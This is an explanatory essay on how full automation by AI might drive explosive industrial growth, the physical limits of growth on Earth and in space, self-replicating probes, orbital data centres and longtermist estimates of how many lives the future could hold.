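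Their second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owners recover that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots are to double every year, each year's output has to cover the cost of a new set of factories, so the factory cost per robot is ten times higher. With this and other corrections, the second estimate also gives a doubling time of about a year or less, though Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. Their appendix ends with a looser conclusion than their main text, that the doubling time would be a few years rather than months or decades.

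### How an input-output table yields a growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaced the single ratio with a model of a whole industrial economy. His 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses *input-output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into each dollar of aluminium. The latest detailed US tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables show the amount of equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast these wear out, so the full set describes what is needed to make nearly everything the economy produces.

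The calculation has three steps:

1. Take out the human workers and add robots and computing as two more industries, whose products every other industry needs.
2. Assume that people consume nothing, so all output goes into making more capital.
3. Find the mix of industries that can all grow together at the fastest rate.

The third step is to solve x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x lists the output of every industry, Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum g.

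Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and needs 70 cents' worth of machinery, a tenth of which wears out every year. After 50 cents for materials and 7 for replacements, 43 cents are left for new machinery. Machinery, and output with it, therefore grows at a rate of 43 ÷ 70, or 0.61 a year, which doubles the economy in 1.1 years with continuous compounding. These inputs are invented, but Binder gets the same rate from the real tables if labour is free and factories keep their present hours.

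He then adds the complications one at a time.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Doubling time at present hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining costs more and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New equipment and buildings take time to enter service | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
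| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Doubling the economy every year is roughly the physical maximum. The same model gives a more realistic doubling time of two to three years if people consume some of what they produce. Both rates are far faster than any growth on record. Today's economy grows slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Nobody builds factories much faster, since there would be no workers to staff them.

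The cost of robots matters more than Binder's popular account suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In the series, that increase lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years when factories run day and night, so growth is still explosive but significantly slower.

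Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the ratio method, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. Tables for 18 rich countries are a better check, and they give broadly similar results. Excluding two countries with unreliable data, the average doubling time with free labour is 1.3 years, and the longest, Germany's, is 1.8 years.

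### Getting there from today's economy

In the second part of the series, Binder models how each industry would change if the economy grew as fast as possible while consumption stayed at today's level. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Machinery and metals can double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Energy grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions.

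Electricity use that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so by that measure growth in the first few years would be below the 30% that counts as explosive. Those years might not feel like a time of abundance either. Investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and builders, pushing up the prices of physical goods, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

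All this assumes that robots copy the methods of 2017, which suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive, so Binder changes the methods, using only ones that exist or once existed. Fully automated firms wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. They could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine designed to last thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more labour and less machinery for each ton. Several such changes together raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

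Cutting the offices is the least speculative of these changes, and it shortens the doubling time to about nine months. Binder also allows for bringing average plants closer to the best ones, but he estimates that a top American plant gets only about 50% more from its inputs than an average one, and that AI could close about a third of that gap. Davidson and Hadshar's tripling from better-run firms looks very generous by comparison.

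### What could hold it back

Energy is the tightest bottleneck Binder finds. In the fourth part of the series, he calculates how long each industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace itself. Electricity generation would take about 1.6 years if the economy gave up fossil fuels and ran on today's solar panels, far longer than any other industry he lists. The whole economy could then double no faster than about every 1.4 years, even if it reinvested all its output, ran its factories day and night and had no offices. With fossil fuels it could double in about seven months, but oil would run short before output had grown fivefold, and burning coal on that scale would be a disaster for the climate.

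Better technology might remove this limit. Binder sketches a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over crops and is designed to last one year instead of 25. With batteries and a thousand kilometres of power line, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Including factories and delays, he estimates that the energy supply could double in about 16 days. This is an upper limit on the speed of growth based on energy alone, and it is uncertain. The solar cells aren't yet in large-scale production, the battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year but nobody has run one for more than hundreds of hours, and Binder relied on Claude to work out how light the factories could be.

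Chips are harder to assess. They have long supply chains, and Binder accepts that chips, robots and vehicles could be tighter constraints than energy. Input-output tables are weak evidence because they record the average inputs per dollar of semiconductors in 2017, when nobody was trying to double production in a year. His model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so he has to assume that the chips and chipmaking tools it imports are made with the same mix of inputs as American ones.

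Construction delays matter more when the economy grows faster. Capital tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could have grown by about 6% in an economy growing 3% a year, but more than fivefold in one that doubles every ten months. If buildings take two years to enter service, Binder's maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which still means doubling in 1.4 years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so shorter delays are realistic for some plants. Delays matter more at the faster rates in the third part of his series, although cheaper machines and better methods still raise the maximum there.

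Some work may also be hard to automate, as in the weak-link models. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This again assumes that those workers have the skills for the remaining task.

Regulation would slow growth, but Binder, like Erdil and Besiroglu, doubts that a ban would hold worldwide, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than the rest. He probably underestimates how long rules can last. He reports that nobody had begun commercial deep-sea mining by 2025, and that the obstacle was unfinished international rules rather than technology. Deep-sea mining offers a much smaller reward, but a country that allowed the robots would also need hundreds of industries or the cooperation of trading partners that have them.

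Weak consumer demand could slow growth even without bans. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition between firms and states to keep reinvestment high. But machines that make machines are worth building only if people eventually want what they produce, and people who already live well might prefer land and one another's company to more manufactured goods.

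Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum added a broader criticism, that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because his growth rates apply only if AI can do the work, owners reinvest and governments permit it. Binder accepts that economists may be right to predict slow growth, but says they are then implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. His calculation makes it hard to accept full automation and still expect 3% growth, unless one can name an input that would run out.

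### Robots in 2026

The machines in these models don't exist yet. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built as of 2025. Reaching 100 million from there would take ten doublings. In August 2026, Binder reported that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models could control robot arms and fly drones. He also wrote that AI was not close to doing everything people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

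He argues that the missing part is control, and some historical evidence supports him. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a clumsy machine, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to as well. But repairing a steel mill at night without human help is much harder than folding laundry.

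Prices are also less settled than the models imply. The robot maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to price a full-sized one at $20,000. Binder's $30,000 is a forecast for mass production, and in his series he puts current costs in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Davidson and Hadshar give $30,000 to $150,000. No robot now sold at any of these prices can replace a worker at most jobs.

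### The heat limit on Earth

Even if every bottleneck were removed, physics would limit growth on Earth. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Human civilisation uses about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. About 200,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth, which reflects roughly 30% of it and absorbs the other 140,000 TW. The absorbed sunlight is about 7,800 times human power use, or just under 2¹³ times, so thirteen doublings would bring power use to about the same level.

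If that power came from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, Earth would have to shed twice as much heat as it does now. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Starting from an average of 15°C (288 kelvin), that means more than 50°C of warming, and problems would begin well before warming reached that level.

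| Doublings of power use | Power | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming from heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 TW | 0.01% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,150 TW | 0.8% | 0.6°C |
| 10 | 18,400 TW | 13% | 9°C |
| 13 | 147,000 TW | 105% | More than 50°C |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases and feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse.

Solar power on the ground largely avoids this problem because most of the sunlight would have turned into heat anyway. But land is limited, and Binder's figures imply that covering all of it with panels would supply about 6,000 TW, a little over eight doublings from today.

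At one doubling a year, power use would reach the thirteen-doubling mark in thirteen years. At four to eight months per doubling, it would take four to nine years, and even at 3% growth a year, it would take only about three centuries. Greater efficiency postpones the date, but each doubling of efficiency allows only one more doubling of output, which is a delay of a year or less if output doubles at least once a year. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so anyone who wants industry to keep doubling has to build most of it away from Earth.

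## Spreading through space with self-replicating machines

Industry that outgrows Earth needs energy and materials from elsewhere, but rockets can carry only a little equipment to start with. Most versions of the vision therefore rely on the *self-replicating probe*, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that uses material at its destination to build copies of itself and send them on. John von Neumann, whose mathematics Binder used to find the fastest possible growth rate, also worked out in principle how a machine could copy itself.

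### Why machines would make the journey

The nearest star after the Sun is just over four light years away. The trip would take more than eight years at half the speed of light, and about 6,600 years at the top speed of the Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. A machine could lie dormant for most of such a journey, but nobody knows how to keep a person dormant for that long.

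The radiation gets worse at higher speeds. At half the speed of light, each hydrogen atom in the ship's path would hit it with about as much energy as a proton used in cancer treatment. Radiation damages electronics too, but a probe can carry many copies of its data and compare them to find errors.

Carrying people also makes a ship much heavier. Armstrong and Sandberg point out in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a ship with several couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons and have "a whole host of social problems". Every extra kilogram takes energy to launch and a great deal of fuel to stop.

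Whether it carries humans or machines, the payload has to rebuild an industry without help from Earth, because communication takes too long. A message from Andromeda, for example, would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth. Human settlers would also need farms and breathable air.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens when life has had so many chances to arise. They argued that if humans could settle every reachable galaxy, older civilisations could have done so already. They used *exploratory engineering*, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can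 perform. The second assumption is full automation, so their plan depends on the kind of robots that the industrial models assume.

The energy would come from a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star to capture much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it from Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms of mirror per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

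They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power is used to lift material into space, half of the material becomes new collectors, and making the collectors takes five years. On these figures, the first square kilometre would lift about 33 kilograms a second, enough in five years to build nearly 700 more. The new collectors would beam their power back to Mercury, which would speed up the mining. Dismantling the whole planet would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

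Going from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the collecting area has to double every seven or eight months on average. That is near the fastest growth Binder found for a whole economy with improved methods, and it has to happen on another planet. But the completion date hardly matters to the argument, since the swarm would still be complete in 165 years if each doubling took three years.

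The swarm would power electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch probes straight at their targets. Travelling farther through empty space takes longer but needs little extra energy, so in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, probes are sent to every reachable galaxy at about the same time. Earlier writers had imagined settlers moving from star to star.

Each probe carries a *replicator*, the part that copies itself, and a rocket for slowing down. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. For comparison, an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak tree, which makes more acorns. The paper's upper limit for the replicator's mass, 500 tons, comes from a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using much more conservative technology.

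On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or a planet, sets up solar collectors and starts to build. It then builds a new Dyson swarm, which sends probes to nearly every star in its galaxy. The replicator would have to double about 27 times to match the mass of one square kilometre of the swarm's mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg give no copying time for the 30-gram machine, but Freitas's design needed 500 years to copy itself. That is only 0.01% of a five-million-year trip to Andromeda, so a slow replicator would barely delay the expansion.

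| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Mass at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Time the swarm needs to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
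| The same with a 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion design. The design with no rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probe, which works only for probes sent to the most distant galaxies.

### Dust, brakes and copying

Armstrong and Sandberg name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. They assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast, which is what a speck weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers at 99% of light speed. For one probe to arrive, a civilisation has to launch about e^(dAρ) of them, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous specks. For the farthest galaxies, this gives 31 probes, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise the 31 to 31¹⁰,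 or more than 700 trillion probes for each galaxy.

Slower probes are much safer because only larger and rarer specks can destroy them. At half the speed of light, the formula requires fewer than two probes per galaxy, or at most about a thousand with ten times as much dust. But the formula assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium would have to be a rod about 18 kilometres long to be that thin. A compact one would have over ten thousand times the cross-section and would need shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a disposable shield flying ahead of the probe but leave it out of their calculations.

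Braking takes a lot of fuel because a rocket has to slow down its remaining fuel as well as its payload. By the relativistic rocket equation, a probe that uses a fission engine to stop from half the speed of light must start braking with about a million times its final mass, so a probe that ends up at 30 grams would start at 31 tonnes. This assumes that the engine captures 90% of the energy that fission can release. At 50%, the probe would start at more than 3,000 tonnes. A magnetic sail, which would slow the probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid the need for most of this fuel, but nobody has tried one at anything like these speeds.

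The replicator's mass therefore matters far more than the table suggests. With a 500-ton replicator, each fission probe would weigh over 500 million tonnes, and the fleet would need tens of thousands of times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg expect Mercury to contain. Their figure of 938 years accounts only for the launch energy. A replicator that heavy would need fusion fuel, perhaps from the giant planets, or a much better way to slow down.

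Nobody has yet built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials. RepRap 3D printers can print many of their plastic parts, but users have to buy the motors and chips. Living things prove that self-replication is possible, but an acorn grows in soil and air that other organisms have been improving for hundreds of millions of years. A probe wouldn't need most of the 400 or so industries in Binder's tables, but it would have to make chips, which no small device can do.

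Many of the best-known doubts about settling space concern human settlers. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Mars is a terrible place to live and that the stars are hopelessly far away. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, make a more detailed case in *A City on Mars* (2023). They stress that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity, and that there has been very little experience with sealed habitats. They also doubt that a settlement could survive without supplies from Earth unless it was very large.

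| Doubt | Human settlers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childhood in low gravity | A basic unknown | Irrelevant |
| Air, food and toxic soil | A constant problem | Mostly irrelevant |
| Radiation | Cancer and other illness | Damaged chips, which shielding and spare parts can offset |
| Distance | Journeys longer than a lifetime | Parts that must last thousands or millions of years |
| Making everything locally | Unsolved | Unsolved |
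| Space law and rival claims | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Replacing people with machines removes the biological objections but leaves the industrial ones, which are more serious farther from Earth. A factory on the Moon could import its chips for decades, so industry within the solar system could begin with partial replication. A probe to another star would need to copy itself fully, without imported parts, and a probe to another galaxy would also have to survive collisions with dust and stop from a very high speed.

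### How much is within reach

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit for light at 16.5 billion light years in every direction. Ord calls the region within this limit the *affectable universe*. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, which is less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower because they count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast, losing speed as space expands. A probe that repeatedly stopped and accelerated again could travel up to twice as far as one that coasts.

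The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. The annual loss is only about one part in five billion. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable.

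Speed matters far more than the starting date, because the volume a probe can reach grows with the cube of its speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. Going from 50% to 51% of light speed would let it reach about 6% more matter, as much as it would lose by waiting roughly 300 million years.

It is very unclear how much of this is usable. Ord notes that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread extremely thinly between the galaxies. But matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, while a star releases less than 0.1% of its mass as starlight. The limit on the number of reachable galaxies depends on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If the acceleration eventually stopped,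 there might be no limit.

Other civilisations could make Earth's share much smaller. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that evolution must pass several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours. With n such steps, the chance of passing them all within a given time grows as the nth power of that time. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so almost all advanced life should appear long after today, which makes humanity look strangely early.

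They explain this with *grabby* aliens, who expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. If such aliens will soon fill the universe, a species like ours can appear only before then. By their estimates, grabby civilisations already occupy 40–50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion.

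An empty sky doesn't refute the model if the aliens travel fast enough, because their light would reach us only shortly before they did. Ord notes that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when astronomers first saw it. But the model depends on humanity being early. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that humanity's timing is less puzzling if evolution had fewer than three hard steps and planets can't stay habitable beyond 50 billion years.

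The aliens might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without leaving obvious signs. If so, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that no one is out there. Armstrong and Sandberg had also thought that settling the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

Their calculations also suggest a reason to doubt their plan. If civilisations had launched fission probes two billion years ago, probes from more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached Earth by now. Nobody has found one, which could mean that technological civilisations are extraordinarily rare, that their probes are hiding, or that travel between galaxies is much harder than the plan assumes.

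### Why growth in space has to slow down

Even the cosmic endowment can't keep industry doubling for long. The Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 21 trillion times present human power use. Power use that doubled every year would reach that level in a little over 44 years. At 30% growth a year, it would take about 117 years. The physics blog Do the Math gets 1,350 years for growth of 2.3% a year.

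After that, the speed of light limits growth. In its first century of travel, a civilisation moving at light speed could reach roughly 15,000 stars. If they were all like the Sun, this would multiply its power by about 2¹⁴, whereas doubling every year for a century would require multiplying it by 2¹⁰⁰.

The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. At that pace, the annual growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Each doubling takes about a quarter of the time that has already passed, so each takes longer than the last. Actual growth would be slower still, because the Milky Way is a thin disc surrounded by almost empty space and the expansion of the universe eventually stops a civilisation from reaching anything new.

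The argument so far concerns energy, but economic output could grow faster than energy use. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky makes a similar case for the economy as a whole. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He estimates that an economy doubling every year would hit a similar limit within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20. These limits are generous, because even light could cross only 250 light years of the galaxy in 250 years.

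Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky responded in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. In the original post, he had granted that so much value per atom was imaginable, but only if lives and societies changed far more radically than they have in all of history. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* reports the argument that economic growth can't continue indefinitely on a constant supply of energy, because efficiency can't rise without limit. The value people place on things may still be able to grow without more energy, but the growth models in the earlier sections describe the production of goods and machines, which requires energy and matter.

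Explosive growth, if it happens, is therefore likely to be brief. It might last a few decades or a couple of centuries, and much slower expansion could follow for billions of years.

### What exists in 2026

No company is close to building a self-replicating probe. The nearest thing to large-scale AI industry in space is the *orbital data centre*, a group of satellites that run AI chips on solar power. Google announced such a project in November 2025, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. China already has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run a language model on them.

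In Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), Aviel Parrack and Fin Moorhouse examine whether such plans make economic sense. The main attraction is energy. A solar panel in the right orbit is almost always in sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Cooling looks manageable at 2–5% of total cost, though critics often call it a fatal problem because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The estimate depends on radiators that nobody has yet used at the necessary scale.

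Almost everything then depends on launch prices. Putting a kilogram into orbit now costs about $1,500. The table gives their cost estimates for a one-gigawatt data centre over five years, each including $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

| Location | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
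| Orbit, at $100 a kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 a kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Even the cheapest orbital case saves only about a fifth, since the chips cost the same everywhere. It assumes engineers can make the equipment about half as heavy as the equipment used on Earth.

SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket on course to reach these prices soon. By early 2026, it had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had caught and reused its lower stage but not yet its upper stage, whose heat shield has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that using each part of the rocket ten times would bring the price to about $93 a kilogram.

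Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Parrack and Moorhouse think three to five years is more realistic if Starship stays on schedule. Without transformative AI, they don't expect orbital data centres to supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but they find it credible that much or even most new capacity in the 2030s could be in space. Their forecast for the 2030s looks bold next to their slow scenario, in which about 1,100 launches in 2031 put four gigawatts into orbit, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030.

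Other assessments are similar or more cautious. Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* suggests that growth in orbital data centers could begin in the early 2030s. Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* expects them to extend ground facilities without replacing them. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, calls orbital data centers a potential strategic alternative at a time when AI may need terawatts of power. At the launch rate in the slow scenario, one terawatt would take more than 270,000 flights.

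These satellites also can't repair themselves. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that failures would disable about 9% of the computing capacity each year, which would leave 62% after five years and less than 1% after fifty. Operators would replace the losses with new satellites from Earth. No rocket programme could supply a Dyson swarm this way, since launching Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors from Earth would take about a billion billion Starship flights. A swarm would need factories in space that can make and repair their own equipment, and building orbital data centres doesn't require anyone to develop such factories.

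## How much value a large future would hold

Longtermists usually measure the value of the cosmic endowment by the number of lives it could support, with estimates ranging from about 10¹⁴ to 10⁵⁸. Some objections would lower these estimates by a few orders of magnitude, which changes little when the numbers are so large, but others would defeat the argument based on them no matter how large they are.

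### Bostrom's count

Bostrom made the best-known count in *Astronomical Waste*. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, because aliens might already occupy parts of any larger region by the time people got there. He used three estimates:

- The supercluster contains 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer running on one star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations a second.
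- Running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

Each star could then run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷, or 10²⁵, minds at once, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He also estimated that, without digital minds, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people if ten billion biological humans lived around an average star. Each second of delay would then mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

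Bostrom's count of digital minds is 10¹⁵ times higher than his count of biological humans, mostly because the digital minds use a star's entire output, while the humans live as if each star had one Earth, which catches about one part in two billion of the light. The digital minds are no more efficient than human brains. Dividing the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts among 10²⁵ minds gives each one 38 watts, and a human brain uses about 20.

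Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes that biological people can also use all of a star's light, by living in artificial habitats around it. That gives 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star and shrinks the gap between digital and biological populations from a factor of 10¹⁵ to about 500,000. The remaining gap exists because a biological person needs farms and living space as well as 20 watts for a brain.

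### Later counts

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. These are totals for all time, so they aren't directly comparable with his estimate of 10³⁸ lives per century. Newberry multiplied the number of people each region could support by how long a civilisation might last there.

| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
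|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The biological figures in the last two rows look too low. Newberry says he multiplied the solar system's 2 × 10¹⁹ people by the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is at least 10¹¹. That makes at least 2 × 10³⁰ people, but he reports 10²⁵.

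The largest scenario accounts for most of the expected number of lives unless its probability is extremely small. Even on the low figure, a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, whereas a 50% chance of extinction next year only halves that total. Newberry estimates 10³⁰ expected lives. For that to be right, the chance of digital minds filling every reachable galaxy could be no more than one in 10²⁴, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that nobody should dismiss the possibility.

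Newberry also estimates how many lives a very sceptical reader should expect. This reader puts the chance of settling the solar system at 1 in 10,000, rules out going farther and expects almost no digital minds. Newberry's answer is 10²⁸ lives, but 10²⁷ ÷ 10,000 is only 10²³.

### From a count to a recommendation

Even if the future could hold a vast number of lives, people may be able to do very little to affect it. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) therefore compare efforts to reduce extinction risk with the distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They think any reasonable estimate of expected future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they also make the comparison using 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes no space settlement and no digital minds.

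| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100: asteroid detection | Pandemic prevention | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

The AI column assumes that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On those figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000 and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this.

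The same figures give the number of expected future lives at which each kind of spending would do as much good as bed nets. That number is about 8 × 10¹⁶ for asteroid detection, about 10¹⁴ for pandemic prevention, and only 25 billion for AI safety. If spending on AI safety were a thousand times less effective, the number would be 25 trillion, still tiny compared with most of the counts of future lives.

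### Adding up lives across time and people

These calculations treat a life a million years from now as worth as much as a life today. Someone with a *pure time preference* gives later wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a present one.

Bostrom's conclusion holds only if any constant discount rate is very low, although he thought it could withstand some discounting. Settling the Virgo Supercluster would take tens of millions of years. A rate of just 0.001% a year divides value by about 10⁴³ over ten million years, which more than cancels 10³⁸ lives a century. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument.

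Longtermists reply that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight just because it comes later, when a broken leg would hurt just as much in the year 3000 as it does now. Economists are more divided, and in one survey only 38% of specialists in discounting favoured a zero rate of pure time preference. People may reasonably care more about their own contemporaries, but that doesn't require the weight of later lives to keep shrinking for ever.

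These estimates also assume that value adds up across people. It might instead level off, with each additional life adding less once billions of flourishing lives exist. Suppose the ceiling is a thousand times the value of the eight billion lives on Earth today, and that today's world is far enough below it that each life still counts at roughly full value. Extinction could then destroy at most the equivalent of about eight trillion lives, whether the future would hold 10²⁴ lives or 10⁵⁴. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety would still save the equivalent of eight lives per $100, far more than bed nets, but asteroid detection and pandemic prevention would save far fewer than bed nets.

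Oddly, though, a ceiling on value would make the importance of creating or saving someone here depend on how many happy people already live in distant galaxies, even if nobody on Earth could ever affect them.

### Creating people

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including that of added people. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who is never born isn't worse off for it, so on this view nearly all of the 10³⁸ lives don't count and the astronomical argument fails.

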